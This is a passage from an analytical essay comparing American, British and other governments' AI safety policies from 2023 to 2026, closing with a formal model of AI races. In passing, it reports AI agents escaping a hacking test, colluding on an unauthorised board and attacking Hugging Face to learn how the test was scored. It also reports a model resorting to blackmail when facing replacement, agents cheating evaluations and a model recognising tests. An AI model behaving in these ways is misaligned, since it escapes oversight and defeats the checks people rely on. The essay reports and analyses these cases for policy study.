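The result depends on including Paris. If we drop it as off-topic, nine entries remain, with eight 1s and a single 0. The overall average becomes 8/9. The American and British averages are 1, and China's is 2/3. The variation then divides like this:

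Total = 8 × (1/9)² + (8/9)² = 8/9

Between countries = 3 × [(1/9)² + (1/9)² + (2/9)²] = 2/9

A quarter of the variation now lies between countries, but this is not evidence that China differs even a little from the other two, or a reason to look for an explanation in Chinese tradition. When nine entries for three countries contain a single 0, the share between countries is always a quarter. The figure would be the same if Britain, rather than China, had missed Seoul.

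Dropping Paris but keeping New Delhi is also inconsistent, because New Delhi dealt with catastrophic risk even less. With only Bletchley and Seoul left, the share of the variation that lies between countries rises to two fifths, again because of one missing Chinese signature. If China's absence from Seoul was not a refusal and we treat it as missing data, every remaining entry is a 1 and there is no variation to explain.

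The perfect result from the full table is no more reliable. The three 0s, which mark refusals, can fall in the twelve entries in 220 ways, and 64 of these give each country exactly one. Refusals scattered at random would therefore show no variation between countries 29% of the time. The entries are also not independent, since Britain and the United States are close allies with identical columns.

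A larger sample of countries would help, but the signatures would still not show whether a new government changed the American or British position on catastrophic risk. Biden and Sunak were in office for both of the texts that deal with that risk, and no later summit asked their successors to sign anything similar. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration and refused to sign the Paris one. Showing that it also reversed its position on catastrophic risk would require other evidence, such as the Trump administration's statements about safety and its domestic policy.

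### The United Nations panel and military AI

Two other decisions in February 2026 help to show what the United States was objecting to. One was the General Assembly's vote to appoint a scientific panel of 40 experts, which will report each year to the United Nations on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The United States asked for a recorded vote and voted against the appointments. They passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay also against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

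The American representative called the panel an overreach of the United Nations' mandate and objected to attempts to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". That is a rivalry narrative, but she was objecting to the United Nations' role and did not deny that AI could be dangerous. The vote is therefore poor evidence about which dangers the United States acknowledges, although it is good evidence about what the country will agree to with other states.

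The same administration did not block the panel six months earlier. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. The United States was willing to stand alone that day, since it forced a vote on a different resolution and was the only country to oppose it. A change of government or moral tradition therefore cannot explain why the United States contested the panel in February but not in August. It may have disliked the experts chosen, since its representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted".

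The other decision came at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed the closing document, the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The Spanish foreign ministry's list has since grown to 45 endorsers, including Britain but not the United States or China.

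The United States and China both endorsed the document from the first military summit, in 2023. The United States also endorsed the second, in 2024, but stopped after Trump returned to office, which fits an explanation based on who governs. That explanation does not work for China, which dropped out in 2024 even though Xi Jinping was in charge throughout. Rivalry might explain both countries' decisions. A report carried by Dawn described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each fears that restraint will leave it worse off if others show none. According to the report, some countries also held back because of tensions between the United States and Europe.

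A Coruña and the panel vote also weaken the suspicion that Britain always follows Washington. The two countries made the same signing decisions at all four AI summits, but Britain endorsed the military document at A Coruña without the United States. At the General Assembly, the British representative advised on how the panel could earn trust, while the American representative attacked the panel.

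The endorsers in A Coruña left out a recommendation for a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS was not surprised, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. These states include China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States, whose moral traditions differ widely. Their shared interest in avoiding limits on their weapons explains the pattern far better than their moral traditions do, at least for this one vote on military AI.

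## American policy from safety to security and dominance

Presidential orders and agency mandates are better evidence of the American position on catastrophic risk than the summit signatures, because they direct what officials and companies do. The signatures could not show whether Trump's administration had reversed that position. In its orders and mandates, the Biden administration treated AI partly as a safety problem, while the Trump administration has treated it mostly as a matter of security and dominance. American politicians often conflate safety, security and dominance, although each can call for a different policy.

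### How the three aims differ

Safety means preventing harm that comes from the AI system itself, including accidents and loss of control. Security means preventing harm by enemies and criminals. Dominance means staying ahead of rivals, whether or not anyone is harmed. Many researchers use "AI safety" to cover preventing misuse as well as accidents, so a government that stops using the phrase may still be working on some of the same dangers.

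Suppose a terrorist uses a model to engineer a pathogen. This is a security problem, since someone is trying to cause harm, but the precautions look much like safety work. Developers have to find out whether the model can give dangerous help and then train it to refuse. A government that cared only about security would still want most of this done.

The risk that a foreign intelligence service will steal a model is a reason to guard it better, whether the goal of policy is security or dominance. Theft matters less if the goal is safety, although a thief might remove the model's safeguards.

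An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, could escape from its test environment without the help of a terrorist or thief, even if the company had excellent defences against outsiders. Security officials would worry once the agent broke into someone else's computers, but the original failure would be one of safety. The obvious remedy is to stop and work out what went wrong, which a government trying to stay ahead of rivals will be reluctant to do because it takes time. The government's response to such an escape is therefore the best test of whether American policy still includes safety.

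### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden signed his executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress, on 30 October 2023. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives special attention to large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Such a model might, for example, help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The last example is a loss-of-control risk, which could arise without a human adversary.

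Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of such models tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Developers also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until official guidance was ready, this included any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

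The order would have given officials some warning about a model that might escape, because companies had to report while they were still training it. But it did not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

Biden also wanted dominance, or something close to it. He wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead", and he wanted to attract the world's AI talent. He differed in counting safeguards as part of leadership and in wanting to promote them with other nations, "including our competitors".

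Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a replacement, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to find anything done under Biden's order that might be an obstacle to this policy, and suspend, revise or rescind it. The word "risk" does not appear in Trump's order, and "safe" appears there only in a citation of the title of Biden's order.

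### Vance's speech in Paris

Three weeks later, Vice President Vance explained the new policy to the governments gathered in Paris, in a speech about AI opportunity. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) reproduces his four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers.

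Vance also argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as saying that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But American Bazaar reported that he also accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance. He promised to block such efforts and to protect American AI and chips from theft. Of the three cases, Vance was worried about the stolen model but showed no interest in the escaped agent.

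Supporters welcomed Vance's speech as a clean break from Biden's approach, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called "fundamentally fear-based" in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. This exaggerates the contrast, since Biden's order began with AI's "promise and peril" and included measures to help small developers and recruit skilled immigrants. But the White House did change which dangers it was willing to talk about.

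### What the renamed institute may test

In June 2025 the administration turned the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested frontier models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI would be industry's main point of contact with the government, guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules, and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

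CAISI's mandate still includes two of the three dangers in Biden's order. CAISI is to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but the mandate omits loss of control and self-replication. CAISI is to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems, though an American model that deceived its own developers would be at least as worrying for safety.

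The words "such as" leave room for other risks. "Demonstrable" is more restrictive, because it would have excluded most work on loss of control in 2025, when AI systems still lacked the capabilities for it. By the summer of 2026, however, companies had disclosed numerous cases of "rogue model hacking", as the liberal think tank Center for American Progress noted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). An agent that escapes and attacks other systems is clearly a demonstrable risk. Yet the administration renamed the institute again without changing its mandate. In November 2026, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, still listed the same risks.

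In July 2025, the White House set out its aims more fully in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with a clear rivalry narrative about a race for global dominance. Kratsios, Marco Rubio and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks called the plan "our roadmap to victory" in a foreword, included in a copy posted by Chiang.

The plan is less hostile to safety than its opening suggests. It says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", a passage that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed (Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*). It calls for CAISI to evaluate such risks together with the developers, and for more investment in biosecurity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also praised the plan's support for research on interpretability, control and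 robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output. If it succeeds, it should help against an escaped agent as much as against a terrorist, whatever reason the government gives for funding it.

CAISI's other tasks have little to do with catastrophe. According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, CAISI was to check whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

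### How much changed in practice

The institute's agreements with companies changed much less than its name did. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024, under Biden. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, then signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

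By that point CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with fewer or no safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do when unrestricted. Officials from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The administration built this substantial programme even though its vice president had mocked hand-wringing about safety.

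The number of evaluations does not show what they covered. NIST emphasised national security and did not explain which terms had changed in the renegotiation, so the institute may have tested more models while dropping work on loss of control. There is some evidence that it kept an interest in how models behave. In 2026 it published a research blog post about AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is a problem even when nobody intends harm.

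The largest practical loss from the revocation of Biden's order was the duty to report. The order had required companies to tell the government about training and test results, whether or not they had signed an agreement with the institute. After the revocation, the government relied on voluntary cooperation. An agreement may well give officials better information than a written report, since it lets officials test the model themselves, but a company can decline to sign one.

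### June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House then began to reconsider its hands-off approach, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks, who had by then left his post, raised concerns. He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it scaled back, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two drafts as nearly identical. The main difference seems to be that the government gets 30 days of early access instead of 90. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary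 on the forum LessWrong, describes the order as a mistake but also as a win for officials concerned with safety over Sacks's allies.

The new order is in some ways a narrower version of Biden's, as the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) shows:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evading human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
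| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that pass a threshold based on classified tests |
| What companies do | Must report on training, security and test results | May give the government up to 30 days' early access |

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models pass the threshold. The 30 days come before a company shares the model with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Trump also wrote that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing. This was a small concession because, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a supporting statute.

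The government went much further ten days later, on 12 June, when Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of Mythos that was open to the public. The rule applied even to foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

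An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too. Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule against exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found the letter novel both in treating an AI model as a controlled item and in treating remote access to the model as an export. For years the Commerce Department had told companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it.

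On 26 June the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

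The Center for American Progress concluded that the "voluntary" system had become licensing in all but name, because companies had seen what could happen to them if they refused a request. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order required but declined to publish it.

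### A return to safety or more security?

The Trump administration, which had promised to remove barriers, had now forced two American models offline, something Biden's administration never did. Almost every detail of the intervention fits a concern for security better than a concern for safety, though someone who looked only at how much the government intervened might conclude that Trump had come round to safety.

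The letter restricted foreigners and left Americans free to use the models, at least in principle. This makes sense if the worry is Chinese or Russian spies, but an agent that might escape is just as dangerous when an American runs it. The order set its threshold by hacking ability alone and gave the decision to an intelligence agency. It does not mention biological weapons, which are also a security problem. Its 30-day window comes when a company is preparing to share a model, but an agent that escapes its test environment has usually done so before then. Biden's reporting rule applied during training, so it was better suited to that danger.

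Security was evidently a real aim of the policy, not just a cover for dominance. A government concerned only with staying ahead would not have switched off two of the country's best models, since doing so hurt an American company and its customers and could only help the company's foreign competitors.

A grudge against Anthropic is another possible explanation for the controls. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that this led some people to suspect the government was singling Anthropic out. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. A review might have made a grudge less likely to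 affect the decision, though the lack of one does not prove there was a grudge. The request to OpenAI, however, suggests that officials were worried about more than one company's models.

A better sign of interest in safety came on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. It includes independent audits and protections against "unintended system access", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That phrase could mean hackers getting into an AI system or an AI agent getting into someone else's system. If it means the second, the White House had at last acknowledged something like the escaped agent. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that officials were considering whether to make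 the commitments binding.

Even so, companies would mostly be checking themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A new government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race and intends to win it.

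### How much the change of administration explains

The reversal of January 2025 is a clear case of AI policy changing for political reasons. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. He had promised to do so during the campaign, so he was not reacting to a new discovery about AI. The United States also had the same main rival, China, and much the same AI companies as the week before.

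Biden and Trump drew on different parts of the same national tradition to justify their AI policies. In his order, Biden credited American success to "the power of our ideals" and the decency of the people, while Trump credited it to free markets and an entrepreneurial spirit in his.

However, policy changed less between the two administrations than their speeches suggest. Both administrations wanted America to lead, tested unreleased models and worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The main changes in January 2025 and the months that followed were that companies no longer had a duty to report and the government dropped loss of control from its official list of dangers.

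A change of administration cannot explain American policy in June 2026, because the president was the same as a year earlier. The main rival and the leading companies were also the same, and the new element was a model with alarming abilities. This case counts against the weak thesis, that politics explains most of the change in national positions. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of Trump, accepts that another administration might have treated Mythos similarly.

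Politics did affect the government's response. The argument over Sacks's objections delayed the order and probably weakened it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had neither prepared nor hired experts, and were now approving models through an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). Khan is hardly neutral, but his account of an unprepared government is consistent with the improvised letter that took two models away from everyone, including Americans.

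It is harder to explain why new evidence changed the administration's mind about hacking but had little effect on how it treated loss of control. Officials may find it easier to act on a danger when they can name an enemy, or Mythos's hacking abilities may have been easier to prove. Rivalry with China could also explain the difference, since it makes spies seem more threatening and delays more damaging. The American record alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the rivalry existed under both presidents.

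The first reversal was fast partly because Biden had acted by executive order, which Trump could revoke on his own. A successor could revoke Trump's framework just as easily. If Congress had made the reporting duty a separate law, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it, and American policy might have changed much more slowly under the same two presidents.

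## Britain under three prime ministers

Britain has had three prime ministers since the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and each has described the danger from AI differently. British moral traditions have hardly changed in that time, so they cannot explain the differences on their own. Party cannot explain all of them either, because Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, who followed the Conservative Rishi Sunak, both led Labour governments.

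### Sunak and extreme risk

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a few days before Bletchley, Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He said that in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people did not need to lose sleep over this yet. He refused to rush into regulation because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.

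Sunak chose instead to improve the government's knowledge. In the same speech he announced the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which would test new models for risks ranging from bias to loss of control. The government's paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute's mission as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI was not a regulator and depended on companies' willingness to let it test their models.

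### Starmer, growth and security

Labour's stated policy was stricter than Sunak's. Before winning the election of July 2024, it promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* that this was still the government's plan in February 2025. But Starmer never passed such a law, and his government put far more effort into economic growth. It published an action plan on the opportunities of AI, told regulators to promote growth and changed planning rules to make data centres easier to build.

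Pinsent Masons saw Britain's refusal to sign in Paris as part of this effort. Starmer was trying to repair relations with the European Union while hoping to gain from Trump's changes to American trade policy, and British technology companies might welcome some distance from European regulation. The firm suggested the refusal was perhaps more a signal to markets and trading partners than a major change in policy.

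A few days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The risks Kyle listed all involve people who intend harm, whereas Sunak had also warned of systems that nobody could control.

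Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and he was largely right. In July 2025, still under Starmer, AISI launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. British officials merely talked less about loss of control, whereas American officials had dropped it from their institute's mandate when they renamed it.

The timing of the change between Sunak and Starmer fits the election and Trump's return to office much better than it fits any new evidence. Scientists had not become more reassuring in the meantime. Pinsent Masons pointed out that an international report that grew out of the Bletchley summit had just warned that more capable AI was creating unforeseen risks.

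### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He wanted governments to agree on principles and standards to make AI development transparent and safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. But he kept Starmer's interest in security and in Washington, and in the same speech he announced a defence partnership on AI with the United States, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*.

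Burnham went further on 30 November, before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. He called on countries to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for it:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
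2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The first guardrail will be the hardest to meet. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI's directors told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A government could sign the compact in good faith and be unable to guarantee its companies would comply. The second and third guardrails are more practical, since companies already know how to report an incident or let an expert test a model.

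At home, Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His government's budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The three governments compare as follows:

| | Sunak | Starmer | Burnham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Conservative | Labour | Labour |
| Dangers it stressed | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Loss of control and cyberattacks |
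| Binding law for frontier developers | None | Promised, not passed | None proposed |
| Position towards other states | Led the Bletchley declaration | Refused to sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi | Proposes the Manchester Compact |

The government twice changed what it acknowledged about AI risk, but its requirements for frontier developers at home stayed the same. A lasting tradition, such as a British preference for light regulation, could explain this, as could lasting interests, such as dependence on American models. Both were present throughout, so the British record is not enough to determine which was responsible.

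### What the evidence of 2026 showed

Burnham may have become more worried than Starmer simply because AI had become more dangerous. Three pieces of evidence could have made him more worried: a break-in by AI agents in July, a cyberattack on a British government department in November and AISI's letter to the prime minister a few days later.

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. The agents got out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

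Unlike ordinary hacking, the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about loss of control, because no criminal or foreign spy told the agents to attack. It showed that agents can cooperate to get around the limits people set, and that a leading company can fail to isolate them. It did not show that people could lose control permanently, so it fits the European Union's definition of loss of control better than the international experts' stricter one.

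People could also interpret the break-in according to what they already believed. On 30 July a group of AI experts and campaigners called for an official investigation in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026)). They wrote that they "unfortunately expected this moment would arrive". The earlier warnings they cited were Mythos, Anthropic's hacking-capable model, and a controlled test in 2025 in which another Anthropic model resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement. A reader who was already less worried might have seen the break-in as a badly run test and concluded that OpenAI needed better engineers.

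The November attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. ABC News reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that authorities did not yet know who was responsible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026).

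If criminals or a hostile state carried out the attack, it was misuse, the risk Starmer's government had stressed all along. Such an attack is a good reason to spend more on cyber defences, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could escape human control. Burnham's domestic response was also one Starmer could easily have made. Burnham ordered reviews of the government's defences and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Starmer's government had introduced a year earlier.

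The strongest evidence for Burnham's new emphasis is de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. In it, AISI's director and its director of research were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Faisal reports that they cited the companies' own figures, including that AI led 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February.

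AISI had also measured how quickly AI was getting better at hacking. According to Woollacott, it had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and it has since fallen further for the strongest models. Doubling every five months makes the tasks about 5.3 times as long after a year, compared with about 2.8 times when they double every eight months.

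The methods for checking AI systems had not kept up. Faisal writes that in AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote in their letter that they "remain highly uncertain" whether AI will advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, as Self (2026) reported in *Burnham*. On that view, a government that waits for proof may wait too long, but one that acts earlier has to make sacrifices to avoid a danger that may never arrive. Ministers have to decide how much a country should sacrifice to avoid an uncertain catastrophe, and their politics or values could reasonably affect the answer.

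### Did the evidence change Burnham's mind?

The order of events rules out part of the explanation that new evidence changed Britain's position. Burnham committed Britain to seeking an international agreement in September, two months before the DWP attack and the letter, so neither can have caused that decision. The letter is dated only one day before he announced the four guardrails, which his office had presumably been working on for longer. AISI may have told ministers much the same thing earlier in private, but the published letter probably did more to support Burnham's position than to create it.

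The Hugging Face break-in did come early enough to influence the September speech. But it happened in the same month that Burnham took office, so we cannot tell from the timing whether the new evidence or the new prime minister mattered more.

A third possibility is that Burnham was responding to voters. In September he said he knew how worried people were, B.T. reported. He later told the Liaison Committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office, according to The Straits Times. The break-in could have influenced him through public concern, even if he would otherwise have paid it little attention.

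### Other governments with the same evidence

Other countries offer a better test, because their governments also learned of the break-in but many kept the same leaders. If Burnham's arrival was the main cause of the change in Britain, those governments should have changed much less.

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, which appears on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They noted that AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and called for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model. They also called for UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

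Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, Anthony Albanese of Australia and Pedro Sánchez of Spain all signed, and all three had been in office since before Bletchley. Australia and Spain had also backed the Bletchley Declaration, which left each country free to choose its own approach. Both countries went considerably further when they asked for mandatory tests, and they did so without a change of prime minister.

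The signatories also come from very different moral traditions. They include the leaders of Iceland, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Türkiye. This somewhat supports the strong thesis, that moral tradition explains little, although these governments gave up almost nothing by signing. Few of their countries have companies that build frontier models, so any mandatory tests would fall mainly on foreign firms.

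France is a useful comparison with Britain because its position changed so markedly. Emmanuel Macron had hosted the 2025 summit, which played down safety. On 9 November 2026 he published another joint declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Canada's copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first government signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI also signed.

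The Paris Call commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models that would cover both misuse and risks from "model misalignment, including loss of control". The text still describes AI as a source of economic progress and makes safe adoption the goal, so Macron had not abandoned his earlier enthusiasm. But after nine years as president, and with no change of party, he had acknowledged a danger that the 2025 declaration left out.

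New evidence therefore explains the shift in 2026, at least in what countries acknowledge, better than changes of government do. This conclusion is tentative because lists of signatories include only the governments willing to sign, and most of the world's governments did not. Leaders may also have copied their allies rather than studied the evidence, which would make 20 signatures much weaker evidence than 20 independent judgements.

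Governments made different commitments in response to the evidence. Britain was not among the first signatories of either statement, although both stayed open for others to sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, France, Japan and India had not signed the September statement either. Burnham's absence is the strangest, because he promised that same week to broker a global agreement.

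Burnham's reasons are not public, but several political ones are plausible. He may have wanted to save his support for an agreement credited to Britain, or thought a broker should not take sides. A call for mandatory testing would also have been awkward for a government with no plans to require it at home. And Burnham was announcing a defence partnership with Trump, who wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

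Politics also affected which evidence Burnham received. AISI could write its letter because Sunak had founded it three years earlier and Starmer had kept it going. Its American counterpart has an annual budget of about $10 million, according to ABC News, and AISI's is about eight times that. Sunak's decision to found AISI continued to influence British policy after two changes of prime minister, one of which brought in a new party. That influence might not survive a third change, since AISI is part of a government department and a future minister could cut its budget or stop publishing its warnings.

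## How rivalry lowers safety between states with the same values

Two states can have the same values, fear a catastrophe equally and still neglect safety if each also fears losing to the other. The United States and China have most of the world's leading AI companies, and neither signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing of frontier models. That does not necessarily mean they worry less about catastrophe than the governments that did sign.

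### The race model

The best-known demonstration comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- Capability (c) is how good the team is at building AI.
- Safety (s) is the level of precautions it chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total).
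- Enmity (e) is how bad it would be for another team to win, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

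Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d, so it compares two payoffs:

Overtaking: just under s − d

Letting the leader win: s(1 − e)

Overtaking is better when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower, so it chooses s = d/e, or total safety if d/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

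| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose total safety, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. It would then expect almost 0.8, instead of the 0.6 it would get by losing. If the leader chooses 0.5, the follower has to go below 0.3 to win, so winning is worth less than 0.3. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking.

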